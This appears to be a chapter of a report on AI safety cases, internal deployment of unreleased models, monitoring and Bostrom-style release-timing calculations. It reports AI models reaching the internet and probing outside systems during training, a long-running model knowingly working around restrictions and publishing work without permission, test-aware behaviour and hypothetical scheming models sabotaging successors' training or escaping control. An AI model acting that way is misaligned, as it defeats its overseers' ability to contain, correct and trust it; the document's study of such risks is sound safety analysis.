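A developer still has to decide whether these measures together are good enough to contain a model. Engineers in other dangerous industries often answer that question with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough under stated conditions. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965.

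In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. They write mainly about deployment, but say the method could also inform a decision to begin training. The table applies the four parts to a hypothetical training run.

| Part | What the developer has to state | Example for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The conditions under which the argument holds | One run, in a particular computing environment, up to a fixed amount of training |
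| Objective | How safe is safe enough | The yearly chance of serious harm to outsiders stays below a fixed level |
| Argument | Why the evidence shows that the run meets the objective | The model cannot reach outside systems, and if it did, staff would stop it before it caused serious harm |
| Evidence | Test results and other support for each claim | Testers have tried to break out, and staff have practised emergency stops |

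Under the safety case method, a developer has to assume that a system is unsafe until it can argue convincingly that the system is safe. A checklist does not require this, since a developer can install every safeguard on the list without asking whether they are enough. The developer also has to justify its own rules in the safety case. If its policy allows training to continue below a certain capability threshold, for example, it has to explain why a model below that threshold is safe.

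The objective can be very demanding. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. No developer could show from experience alone that it met this standard. Under the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory infections, ruling out a higher rate would take about 30 million years without such an event (3 ÷ 0.0000001). The developer would have to rely on knowing how the system works and why its protections would hold.

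OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its September guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. To support the claim about alignment, for example, the company has to look for training tasks that reward cheating, and check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Reportedly, OpenAI is putting the guidelines into practice internally and expects to revise them.

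The guidelines also require another member of the team to look for weaknesses in the argument and write a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. Those running the training have to reply. The document then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, and any one of them can veto the run. Senior staff in charge of a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

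Letting any one of the company's leaders veto a run is a sensible protection against an optimistic majority. But they all work for the company that wants the run to succeed, and a chief scientist or head of research is partly judging the value of their own programme. The guidelines give internal oversight bodies access to the documents, and auditors enough access to check them, but only the leaders can veto a run.

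OpenAI's safety case for its September run depended on two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Monitoring raised an alert, but an alert protects outsiders only if somebody then stops the run.

The safety case was wrong but still useful, because it recorded OpenAI's assumptions. OpenAI could therefore see that the incident undermined the argument for the run, and it then paused its other work with its most capable models as well. The new guidelines require a plan for pausing every run that depends on an assumption when staff discover that the assumption is false.

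### Criticism of AI safety cases

Safety engineers doubt that AI developers have adopted much more than the name "safety case". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that writers on AI usually present a safety case as a justification for releasing a finished system. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and keep revising it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe to use because its designers made careful decisions throughout development, and tests such as firing birds into the engine are only one part of the argument. An AI developer may have little evidence of safety except tests that found nothing wrong.

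Feakins and colleagues worry that such documents will become "paper safety", which merely confirms what a company has already decided to do. They want developers to first identify how a system could cause harm, then assess each risk and set an acceptable level, and only then argue that they have met it. They also object to splitting the argument into separate cases for different stages, because a decision early in training can affect whether later safeguards work.

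OpenAI's September guidelines partly answer this criticism, since they apply during training and require the company to examine its training tasks for faults. But they cover decisions about starting or continuing reinforcement learning, which comes after OpenAI has chosen the model's design and trained it on a huge amount of text. A full safety case would also cover those earlier choices, including whether to filter the data and whether to build such a general system.

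Feakins and colleagues also dispute a suggestion they find in earlier work on AI, that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think the opposite may be true, because the less anyone understands a powerful system, the more its safety depends on the organisation around it. In September a person saw the alert within minutes but the run continued for hours, so a safety case for training should also cover what employees do when an alert arrives and whether they feel free to stop an expensive run.

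Other critics think that the methods of older industries may not work for AI, even if developers follow them carefully. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, explains that engineers first draw a boundary between the system they control and its surroundings, then argue that the system is safe in the conditions they designed it for. A capable AI model can undermine this argument by crossing the boundary. Once it reaches the internet, it is in conditions that the argument never covered, and that is when outsiders most need protection. OpenAI itself accepts that it will be difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

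Westover goes further and argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers will therefore have to rely on judgement while the company presses them to let it continue, and they may end up approving dangerous work. Westover also compares waiting for a safety case to fail with driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, since the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects. The comparison is aimed at schemes for judging whether a particular model is safe to deploy. Reviewing each training run, as OpenAI proposes, would let the company stop earlier, but the company still would not know how close it was to serious danger.

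There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, even in older industries, though Buhl and colleagues note that most practitioners consider them effective. In AI, they are currently more useful for exposing weak arguments than for proving strong ones. A developer should not continue the run unless it can write a plausible safety case, and even then it needs strong barriers in case the argument is wrong.

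### Whether a pause shows that a company can restrain itself

On the favourable reading, OpenAI gave up time and money to make its training safer when no law had forced it to. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She thinks pacing AI development means companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. OpenAI's caution about Astra is the best support for the favourable reading, because Astra had not attacked anybody and the company acted on its own tests. In September, the company also stopped far more than the single run in which the model had reached the internet. It has said it expects to "hit pause" again.

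On an unfavourable reading, OpenAI improved its containment only after its models had shown how bad it was. The Hugging Face intrusion came before the August measures, and the September incident came just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes the September halt as the second in three months. By then, lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. A company that cared little about safety might still have paused to keep its staff.

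A pause is stronger evidence that a company is careful if a less careful company would probably not have paused. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be restrained or reckless. After a public incident, a restrained company might pause 95% of the time and a reckless one 60% of the time, since both would be under pressure. Seeing a pause should then raise the observer's confidence that the company is restrained only from 50% to 61%. If the only trigger is an internal test, the figures might be 70% and 10%, and a pause should raise confidence to 88%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the decision about Astra is better evidence than the September pause. The Astra decision is still imperfect evidence because OpenAI made it weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI's own policy required safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level.

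The absence of a pause is harder to interpret. In August, Anthropic said its most capable models did not require one as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. It may have been right, but its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests after the company accidentally gave them internet access. A company that pauses may have more problems to fix or be more willing to admit them, so pauses alone are a poor basis for comparing the two companies.

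A developer's willingness to pause work on a model is also different from its ability to contain one. OpenAI's pauses are evidence that it will stop when it discovers a serious problem, but the incidents indicate that it discovered some problems only after a model had got out. A developer that wants to justify dangerous training by promising to keep the model in the laboratory needs to be good at both, because a pause cannot undo an intrusion or recover stolen weights.

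Deciding when to resume also tests a company's restraint, though it attracts less attention than stopping. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) raised the question of whether AI companies' financial ambitions would override their concern for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and Freedman expected the length and strength of efforts at restraint to depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to verify alignment inside a company. In September, OpenAI both set the conditions for resuming and decided when it had met them.

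## Using a model inside the company before release

A developer's own staff are usually the first to use a new model for work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish this internal deployment from development because the model now performs tasks and produces value, though only for the organisation that built it. The developer then has to remove some of the barriers it used in testing, because a model that repairs the company's software needs access to that software.

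Using a model on the company's real systems carries different risks from a contained test, so a developer must justify it separately, even if it had good reason to build the model and has not released it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers two kinds of misalignment, one that the company knows about and one that appears only in certain situations. In both cases it rates catastrophic harm as more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use.

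### What changes when staff start to use a model

Kwon and Casper write that many of a public model's safeguards can be missing when the company uses the model internally. Employees may use a helpful-only version, rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools. The model may read private code, start training runs and direct other AI models with little human oversight. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work.

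Lighter safeguards can be reasonable for internal use than for public release. An employer knows who its employees are and can dismiss one who misuses a model, and some researchers need a model that will answer dangerous questions. But these reasons apply only to misuse by people. A misaligned model may act against the company's wishes even when a trustworthy employee gave it the task.

In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI warned that companies often run models internally before much safety testing and without the usual safeguards. Chan thought this might have contributed to some of the year's incidents but did not name one. The best-known incidents, including the intrusion into Hugging Face, happened during tests, so they are only indirect evidence about everyday use by staff. Chan also said that published test results for a model with its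 safeguards on may reveal little about the same model running inside the company with its safeguards off.

Outsiders also have few ways to notice a problem. When a public product goes wrong, customers complain and journalists investigate, but this doesn't happen with an internal model. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial plans to the regulator before testing a drug.

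### How internal use could cause serious harm

METR concluded in January 2025 that companies were testing models too late, because a model could cause harm before release if it were stolen, if employees misused it or if it pursued unintended aims. It wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest. It pointed out that laboratories handling dangerous pathogens need strong security long before they have a product. METR still considered tests before public release necessary. It also objected that a company that keeps a model secret puts people at risk without their knowledge or consent.

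*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) is a report from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Stix and colleagues expected companies to use their models to automate the work of their own AI researchers, because that labour is scarce and valuable. The company furthest ahead could then extend its lead. They worried that a company might unknowingly give this work to a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. As the model took over more research, perhaps including safety research, it would gain access to more resources while fewer people checked what it did. They also feared that very rapid progress inside one company could give that company enough power to threaten democratic institutions before anybody outside noticed.

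Stix and colleagues acknowledged that little was publicly known about internal deployment, so their account was largely a forecast. Their forecast about research has held up well, since Anthropic's staff now use an unreleased model to make training data. It is harder to establish whether such a model might be scheming, and Anthropic devotes much of its risk report to that question.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) organises these dangers by means, motive and opportunity, three ideas borrowed from criminal investigation. A model or an employee needs all three to do serious harm. The table gives examples of the evidence the paper recommends that developers report.

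| Source of harm | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts against the company's wishes | Its skill at programming and AI research, and at reasoning covertly | Cheating on tasks, or misbehaving when testers set a trap | Its permissions, and how well monitoring would catch it |
| An employee or contractor misuses the model | How much it adds to what public models offer | Results of staff vetting, and past security violations | Who can use which version, and what records the company keeps |

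Either source could lead to a catastrophic attack on the public, the loss of the model's weights, or sabotage of the company's own research. Sabotage is the most specific to internal use. A model that helps build its successor could corrupt the successor's training data or the automated systems that grade the successor's answers, and the damage could grow with each generation.

Since harm needs all three factors, a developer could in principle make its case by ruling out just one. It might argue, for example, that a model with bad aims would be too weak to act on them without getting caught. That argument may be sound for today's model, but the developer must make it again for each more capable model. An argument that the model lacks the opportunity to cause harm has a different weakness, because the developer gains most from a model when it gives the model wide access.

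Delaney and colleagues leave honest mistakes out of their scheme, such as faulty code from a model that has misunderstood its task. A developer still has to guard against these, but it can treat them much like mistakes by human staff.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the best-documented case of internal deployment going wrong. OpenAI had allowed limited, monitored use of a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Where earlier models would have given up when a restriction blocked them, this one sometimes looked for a way around it, in at least one case knowingly.

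OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this. Many of the usual controls also judge one action at a time, and a long series of harmless-looking actions can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions.
- It built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it.
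- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no successful serious attempts to bypass the safeguards.

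OpenAI stopped using a valuable model while it made repairs, then published an unflattering account of what had happened. But the replay is weak evidence that the repairs were sufficient. OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these same failures, so it was testing them where they were most likely to work. The replay also measured whether the safeguards caught bad actions, not whether the model had stopped attempting them. Better memory can help only if the model had forgotten its instructions, and in at least one case it violated them knowingly. Saunders's warning against patching a dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause therefore applies here, although this behaviour was far from catastrophic.

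When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the model may continue. This lets a user restart useful work quickly after a false alarm, but a user in a hurry may dismiss a real alarm, and an employee who is misusing the model will dismiss it. For serious alerts, someone other than the user should decide.

### Whether limited use is a necessary part of safety testing

OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers must combine testing with limited, closely monitored use. If a model has a fault that appears in one long session in 1,000, a test of 200 sessions has only an 18% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.999^200), while 3,000 sessions of staff use have a 95% chance. Staff also give a model tasks that testers would not think of.

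However, those 3,000 sessions would contain three failures on average, each on the company's working systems. Staff and outsiders would bear the risk before the company had the evidence to judge it. The company can at least tell employees that a model is experimental, and perhaps let them decline to use it, but people outside the company do not have that choice.

The model affected people outside OpenAI when it published some of its work on a public website without permission. OpenAI withdrew the work quickly, but other participants in a programming contest had already seen it, and six record-setting entries drew on it. This did no obvious harm and may have helped the contestants, but OpenAI could not take the information back. The same would have been true if the model had published a company secret or a working attack.

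That failure happened during an internal evaluation, which weakens OpenAI's argument. If a long evaluation could reveal the problem, OpenAI might have found it by running similar evaluations in a closed environment before staff began using the model. In the later replay, OpenAI recreated tasks from internal use, though imperfectly, so it could also test a new model on copies of work staff had given to earlier models before letting them use it. This would take time and computing power, and some faults would still appear only in real use.

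OpenAI has a stronger argument when it compares limited internal use with a broad release. A public product would expose many more people to the same fault and would be harder for the company to pause. But a developer should also compare limited internal use with longer testing and with not using the model at all.

Limited use inside the company, like van de Poel's gradual introduction of a technology, is a reasonable last test for faults whose effects will probably be small and repairable, but not for catastrophic faults.

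### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report is one of the most detailed public attempts to show in advance that internal use is safe. It covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, including Model 2, and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. According to SiliconANGLE, the company had rated the risk "very low" in February and raised its estimate after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

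Anthropic considers its models unlikely to be highly capable of doing harm without anyone noticing. It also considers it very unlikely that it has missed severe bad aims that affect a model's behaviour in all situations. If a model has bad aims only in certain situations, Anthropic expects little harm, and thinks its monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic bases its claim about hidden aims on four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, its examination of how it trained the current models, and its tests of those models. It treats each line as showing only that such aims are "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but concludes from all four that they are "very unlikely". That conclusion is sound if the lines are independent. For example, if hidden bad aims start at even odds and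 each line cuts the odds to a third, four independent lines would reduce them to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1%. If all four shared the same flaw and amounted to a single line, the probability would be 25%. One possible shared flaw is that models behave well because they recognise a test. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that this may be more common than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's assessment of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. In the terms of Delaney and colleagues, they relied more on a lack of means than on a lack of motive or opportunity.

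They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's agreement and its criticism are compatible. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the company can use it without risking one, even if nobody can tell what the model's aims are. Once the company has a model strong enough to cause a catastrophe, it will need better evidence about aims and monitoring than the evidence METR found inadequate.

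Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. With more access, METR might have found stronger evidence of safety, or more problems.

METR got more access for a later assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. If so, the company's staff were already using the kind of model the threshold was meant to flag.

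Readers cannot fully check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, since faster competitors could add to the danger. But the removal leaves the public relying on METR's interpretation of evidence that METR acknowledged often had several plausible readings.

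Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, thinks outside reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about loss of control are still too imprecise to verify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a company may have trained its models to do well on the available tests. If Cotra is right, outside reviewers who only check a company's argument will miss much of the problem, so they also need to run their own investigations.

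In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident (METR, 2026). A model that only staff have used has no such record, so its developer needs better evidence from tests to reach the same confidence. The internal model may also be more capable and have wider access than a released one.

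### What a developer should show before staff use a model

A developer should first say what it wants the model to do and why an existing model would not be good enough. Saving engineers' time is a weak reason to put outsiders at risk, because the company gets most of the benefit. Finding faults before the public encounters them is a better reason, but it only justifies giving the model to a small group for a limited period.

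The developer should then test the model as staff will use it, with the same tools, permissions and safeguards, and for as long as a real task would last. Anthropic's 24-hour review before the wide internal use of Mythos Preview gave the company time to consider results it already had. But 24 hours is too short to observe a week-long session, so developers of long-running models have to allow more time.

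Next, the developer should explain in writing why internal use would be safe, covering both misbehaviour by the model and misuse by employees. The argument should state whether it depends on a lack of means, motive or opportunity, and what finding would overturn it. If it relies mainly on the model's limited abilities, the developer needs a margin for skills that its tests have missed. If the model might be capable of causing a catastrophe, the developer should also have good evidence about the model's aims, and safeguards that would work even if that evidence were wrong. If the developer cannot provide these, it should run the model only in a contained test, or not at all.

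Monitoring has to work before the first employee gets access to the model. Anthropic's experience suggests that a written policy is not enough. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* notes a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. A developer could check for such gaps by having a harmless test program attempt a forbidden action in each system the model will use, and confirming that the monitoring raises an alert and stops the action.

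A company should at first limit the model to work that people can inspect and undo, such as proposing changes to a copy of the company's code. At this stage the model should have no control over its own monitoring, its weights or the training of its successor. Staff can widen its permissions as evidence accumulates, although a clean record on minor tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave with much more power.

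Approval should also expire, because employees can retrain an internal model or connect it to new systems at any time, and there may be no new version to prompt another review. METR (2026) favours regular assessments of a whole company over checks on single models at release. It had tried this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Between such assessments, a developer should repeat its own review whenever it gives a model substantially more ability or access, since a model that was safe when it could only suggest code may not be safe once it can start a training run.

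## How long to wait between building a system and releasing it

A company that already uses a new system in its own work must decide how long to keep it from the public. A longer wait gives researchers more time to find and fix faults. But the people the system might have helped go without it, and one company has a technology that nobody else can use or examine.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate how long developers should wait before releasing a system far more capable than people. Under many of his assumptions, they do best to move quickly until such a system exists and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

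### A calculation for people alive today

Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance, which means he counts only the interests of people who already exist. On an impersonal view, he would also have to count the generations who will never live if humanity dies out. He leaves that analysis for later work.

The passengers in Häggström's taxi lose only five minutes if the driver waits for the bridge. Bostrom thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them, so waiting is dangerous too.

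His simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would cut everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

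(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on how much people stand to gain, and falls to 33% if success would add only 20 years to the average life.

The general condition is x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If those 20 extra years came with a life twice as good, the limit would rise from 33% to 67%. These limits apply only to a choice between launching now and never launching, but a developer can also wait until the system is safer.

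### What a delay gains and costs

Suppose that the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and that safety research reduces it by the same fraction every year. Waiting lowers the risk, but more people die of other causes before the launch. Bostrom shows that life expectancy is highest after a wait of

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where r is the rate of safety progress (0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year). If the formula gives zero or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

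If the risk from launching starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die in that year, and four fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting also loses 2% of people. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, so the best wait is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year's work lowers it by five points, and the best wait is 9.4 years.

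The table gives some of his results. The second column, which follows from his formula, is the highest risk at which launching is better than waiting.

| Yearly fall in risk | Highest risk at which to launch | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk | Best wait from 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
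| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow progress on safety favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress favours a short wait because the work is soon done. The result for slow progress is hard to accept, because if safety improves by only 1% a year, the calculation favours launching at once even when the launch has about a 50% chance of killing everyone.

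### Why safety work might speed up once the system exists

Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress and divides time into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody has built the system. Researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they cannot test their methods on the system itself. In Phase 2, the developer has built the system but not released it. Researchers can examine it under controlled conditions, build oversight into it and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects a "safety windfall" early in this phase, followed by slower progress once researchers have solved the easier problems.

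In one of his scenarios, the system already exists. Its risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. He also discounts future years of life by 3% a year, assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and allows for some aversion to gambling with one's life. The last column in the table follows from his schedule.

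| Risk when the system first exists | Best pause | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |

These pauses all end exactly at the point where Bostrom assumes progress slows. The calculation therefore gives a reason to pause for as long as safety work is going unusually well, but no way to predict how long that will be.

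There is some evidence for a windfall, since OpenAI could design a monitor for its long-running model's misbehaviour only after seeing that misbehaviour. But the figure of 70% a year is an assumption, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that a developer may not know how much progress it has made.

If the windfall begins only when the system exists, that is also a reason to build it sooner. Suppose the system is five years away, the risk is 20% and research lowers it by 5% a year until then. The best pause is then 9.4 months, so the launch comes after 5.8 years with a risk of about 9%. By Bostrom's calculation, a developer that could build the system immediately would do best to build it and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be slightly higher, about 10%, but people would get the benefits four and a half years earlier. This assumes that the developer could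 guard the system as well today as in five years' time, which is doubtful after the containment failures of 2026.

Bostrom also considers a developer that does not know how risky its system is and learns about the risk from tests, which more dangerous systems fail more often. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed date. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a scenario with faster progress in the later years, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because the developer can launch early when the results are good. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

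### Pauses that do more harm than good

Bostrom does not think his results justify any particular policy, partly because nobody fully controls the timing and a badly run pause could make things worse. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another one when they need it. Regulators may demand paperwork that does not reduce the real danger. Work may move to less careful companies and countries, or into the military if the pause exempts it. If chips and algorithms keep improving while training is on hold, progress may be sudden and more dangerous when the pause ends. A short pause could also become permanent, and nobody would get the benefits of the technology.

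He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use some of its lead for extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months. On his schedule, a pause of 3.6 months would lower a 50% risk only to about 35%, and the best pause for a starting risk of 50% is 1.3 years. A pause that long would require rivals to wait too. That probably means government action or an international agreement, both of which carry more of the dangers on his list.

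### What the critics object to

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He suspects that most ordinary people would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He has no survey data for this guess, but he is right that a developer cannot assume people want to take a gamble just because it would raise their life expectancy. He also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

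Readers made similar objections in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One pointed out that people want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a more complex ethical view and did not endorse the person-affecting stance as a whole. He also argued that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. These two may roughly cancel out, but nothing comparable offsets the wish for humanity to continue.

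The calculation gives no weight to the wish that humanity continue. Bostrom notes that the risk in the calculation could also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. A 20% chance that everyone dies therefore counts the same as the certain death of one person in five, although only the first could end human history.

A commenter who defended the stance thought that most people care mainly about the living, citing falling birth rates and how little attention politics gives to the distant future. But even a modest concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. Another commenter reran the calculation for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. Their remaining life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. By Bostrom's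 formula, the longer wait would reduce the chance of extinction from about 19% to about 6%.

The result also depends on how fast safety improves, which nobody can measure reliably. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait in the simpler calculation is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, 3.9 years if it falls by 50% and 1.7 years if it falls by 90%. A developer that wants to launch soon could choose a rate that supports its plan.

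The size of the benefit matters just as much. If a successful launch would add 20 years to people's lives instead of more than a thousand, the best wait, starting from a 20% risk with 10% progress, rises from 8 months to about 11 years. Some commenters thought medicine might extend lives without a superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait but does not estimate how likely such medical progress is.

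Häggström fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's conclusions literally, and that Bostrom can answer any criticism by saying he was only exploring one perspective. Bostrom states the limits of his analysis clearly, from the title onwards. But he also calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" without repeating those limits, and readers will remember the analogy more easily than the limits. The calculation is a poor guide for a company deciding when to release an ordinary language model, because delaying such a model by a few months would not shorten anyone's life by centuries.

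### What can go wrong while a company waits

Bostrom assumes that the new system can cause a catastrophe only when its developer launches it, so he leaves out the danger that someone steals the system, that it escapes or that its developer misuses it. He also assumes that the developer can't shut the system down while researchers work on a safer one. He does allow for a world that becomes more dangerous during the pause. If the general death rate doubles, the best pause for a system with a 20% risk falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

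*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a 2025 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, discusses the danger a system poses inside the company that builds it. Kokotajlo defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He expected the leaders of a project that built one to keep it secret for months while they used it to build even more powerful systems, because they would fear a public backlash, a government shutdown and faster competition. He guessed that companies already took three to nine months to announce a new capability.

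He predicts that only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy, and that a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He distinguishes between faults that a system leaves for people to find and faults that lead it to stop people from noticing or fixing them. Once the system is more capable than its makers and has wide access, a single fault of the second kind could be catastrophic. A small, hurried team with a stake in success is more likely to miss it.

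Kokotajlo worries about the power that even a safe system would give its owners. They could use it to take over the government, or just to escape punishment for reckless decisions they made while building it. He once believed the best protection was for well-meaning people to build AGI first, but he now thinks even they would be tempted to abuse it.

He also used to think openness would speed up a race, but he changed his mind because he expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and foreign governments to learn the secret through spying. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept its work secret from the US Congress, but Soviet spies learned about it.

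Kokotajlo wants companies to report what their best internal systems can do, publish their safety cases, let employees criticise those cases in public, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every system in internal use. He does not want them to publish the weights. He estimates that these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety work. They would also create openings for misuse. If one researcher in a thousand were dishonest, at least ten dishonest people would have access, so the monitoring would have to be good.

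Anthropic and OpenAI have since been more open about their internal models than Kokotajlo predicted. But both companies chose what to publish, and most outsiders could not test the systems themselves. Kokotajlo's argument is strongest against hiding a system's existence and abilities. It does not rule out delaying the release of a system that outsiders know about and can study.

### The case against delaying public release alone

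AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* (July 2026) recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. The note explicitly presents this conclusion as tentative and says that further discussion could change it.

The argument is that a safety check just before public release would come too late. A company first uses a system internally to do AI research, and that system helps to build a more capable successor. If the first system has bad aims, it may pass them on. By the time the company considers releasing a successor that could take over the world, the dangerous step has already happened. The successor might behave well in tests, persuade people to release it, or escape. Commercial and military rivals would also add to the pressure to deploy it. METR made the same argument in 2025 about more ordinary dangers.

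If a company delays release but continues its research, the gap between its best system and the public's grows. Suppose its best system becomes twice as capable every four months. After a delay of 16 months, about as long as Bostrom's 1.3-year pause, the company would release a system one sixteenth as capable as the one it uses internally. The delay would not create this gap if the company stopped improving its systems in the meantime.

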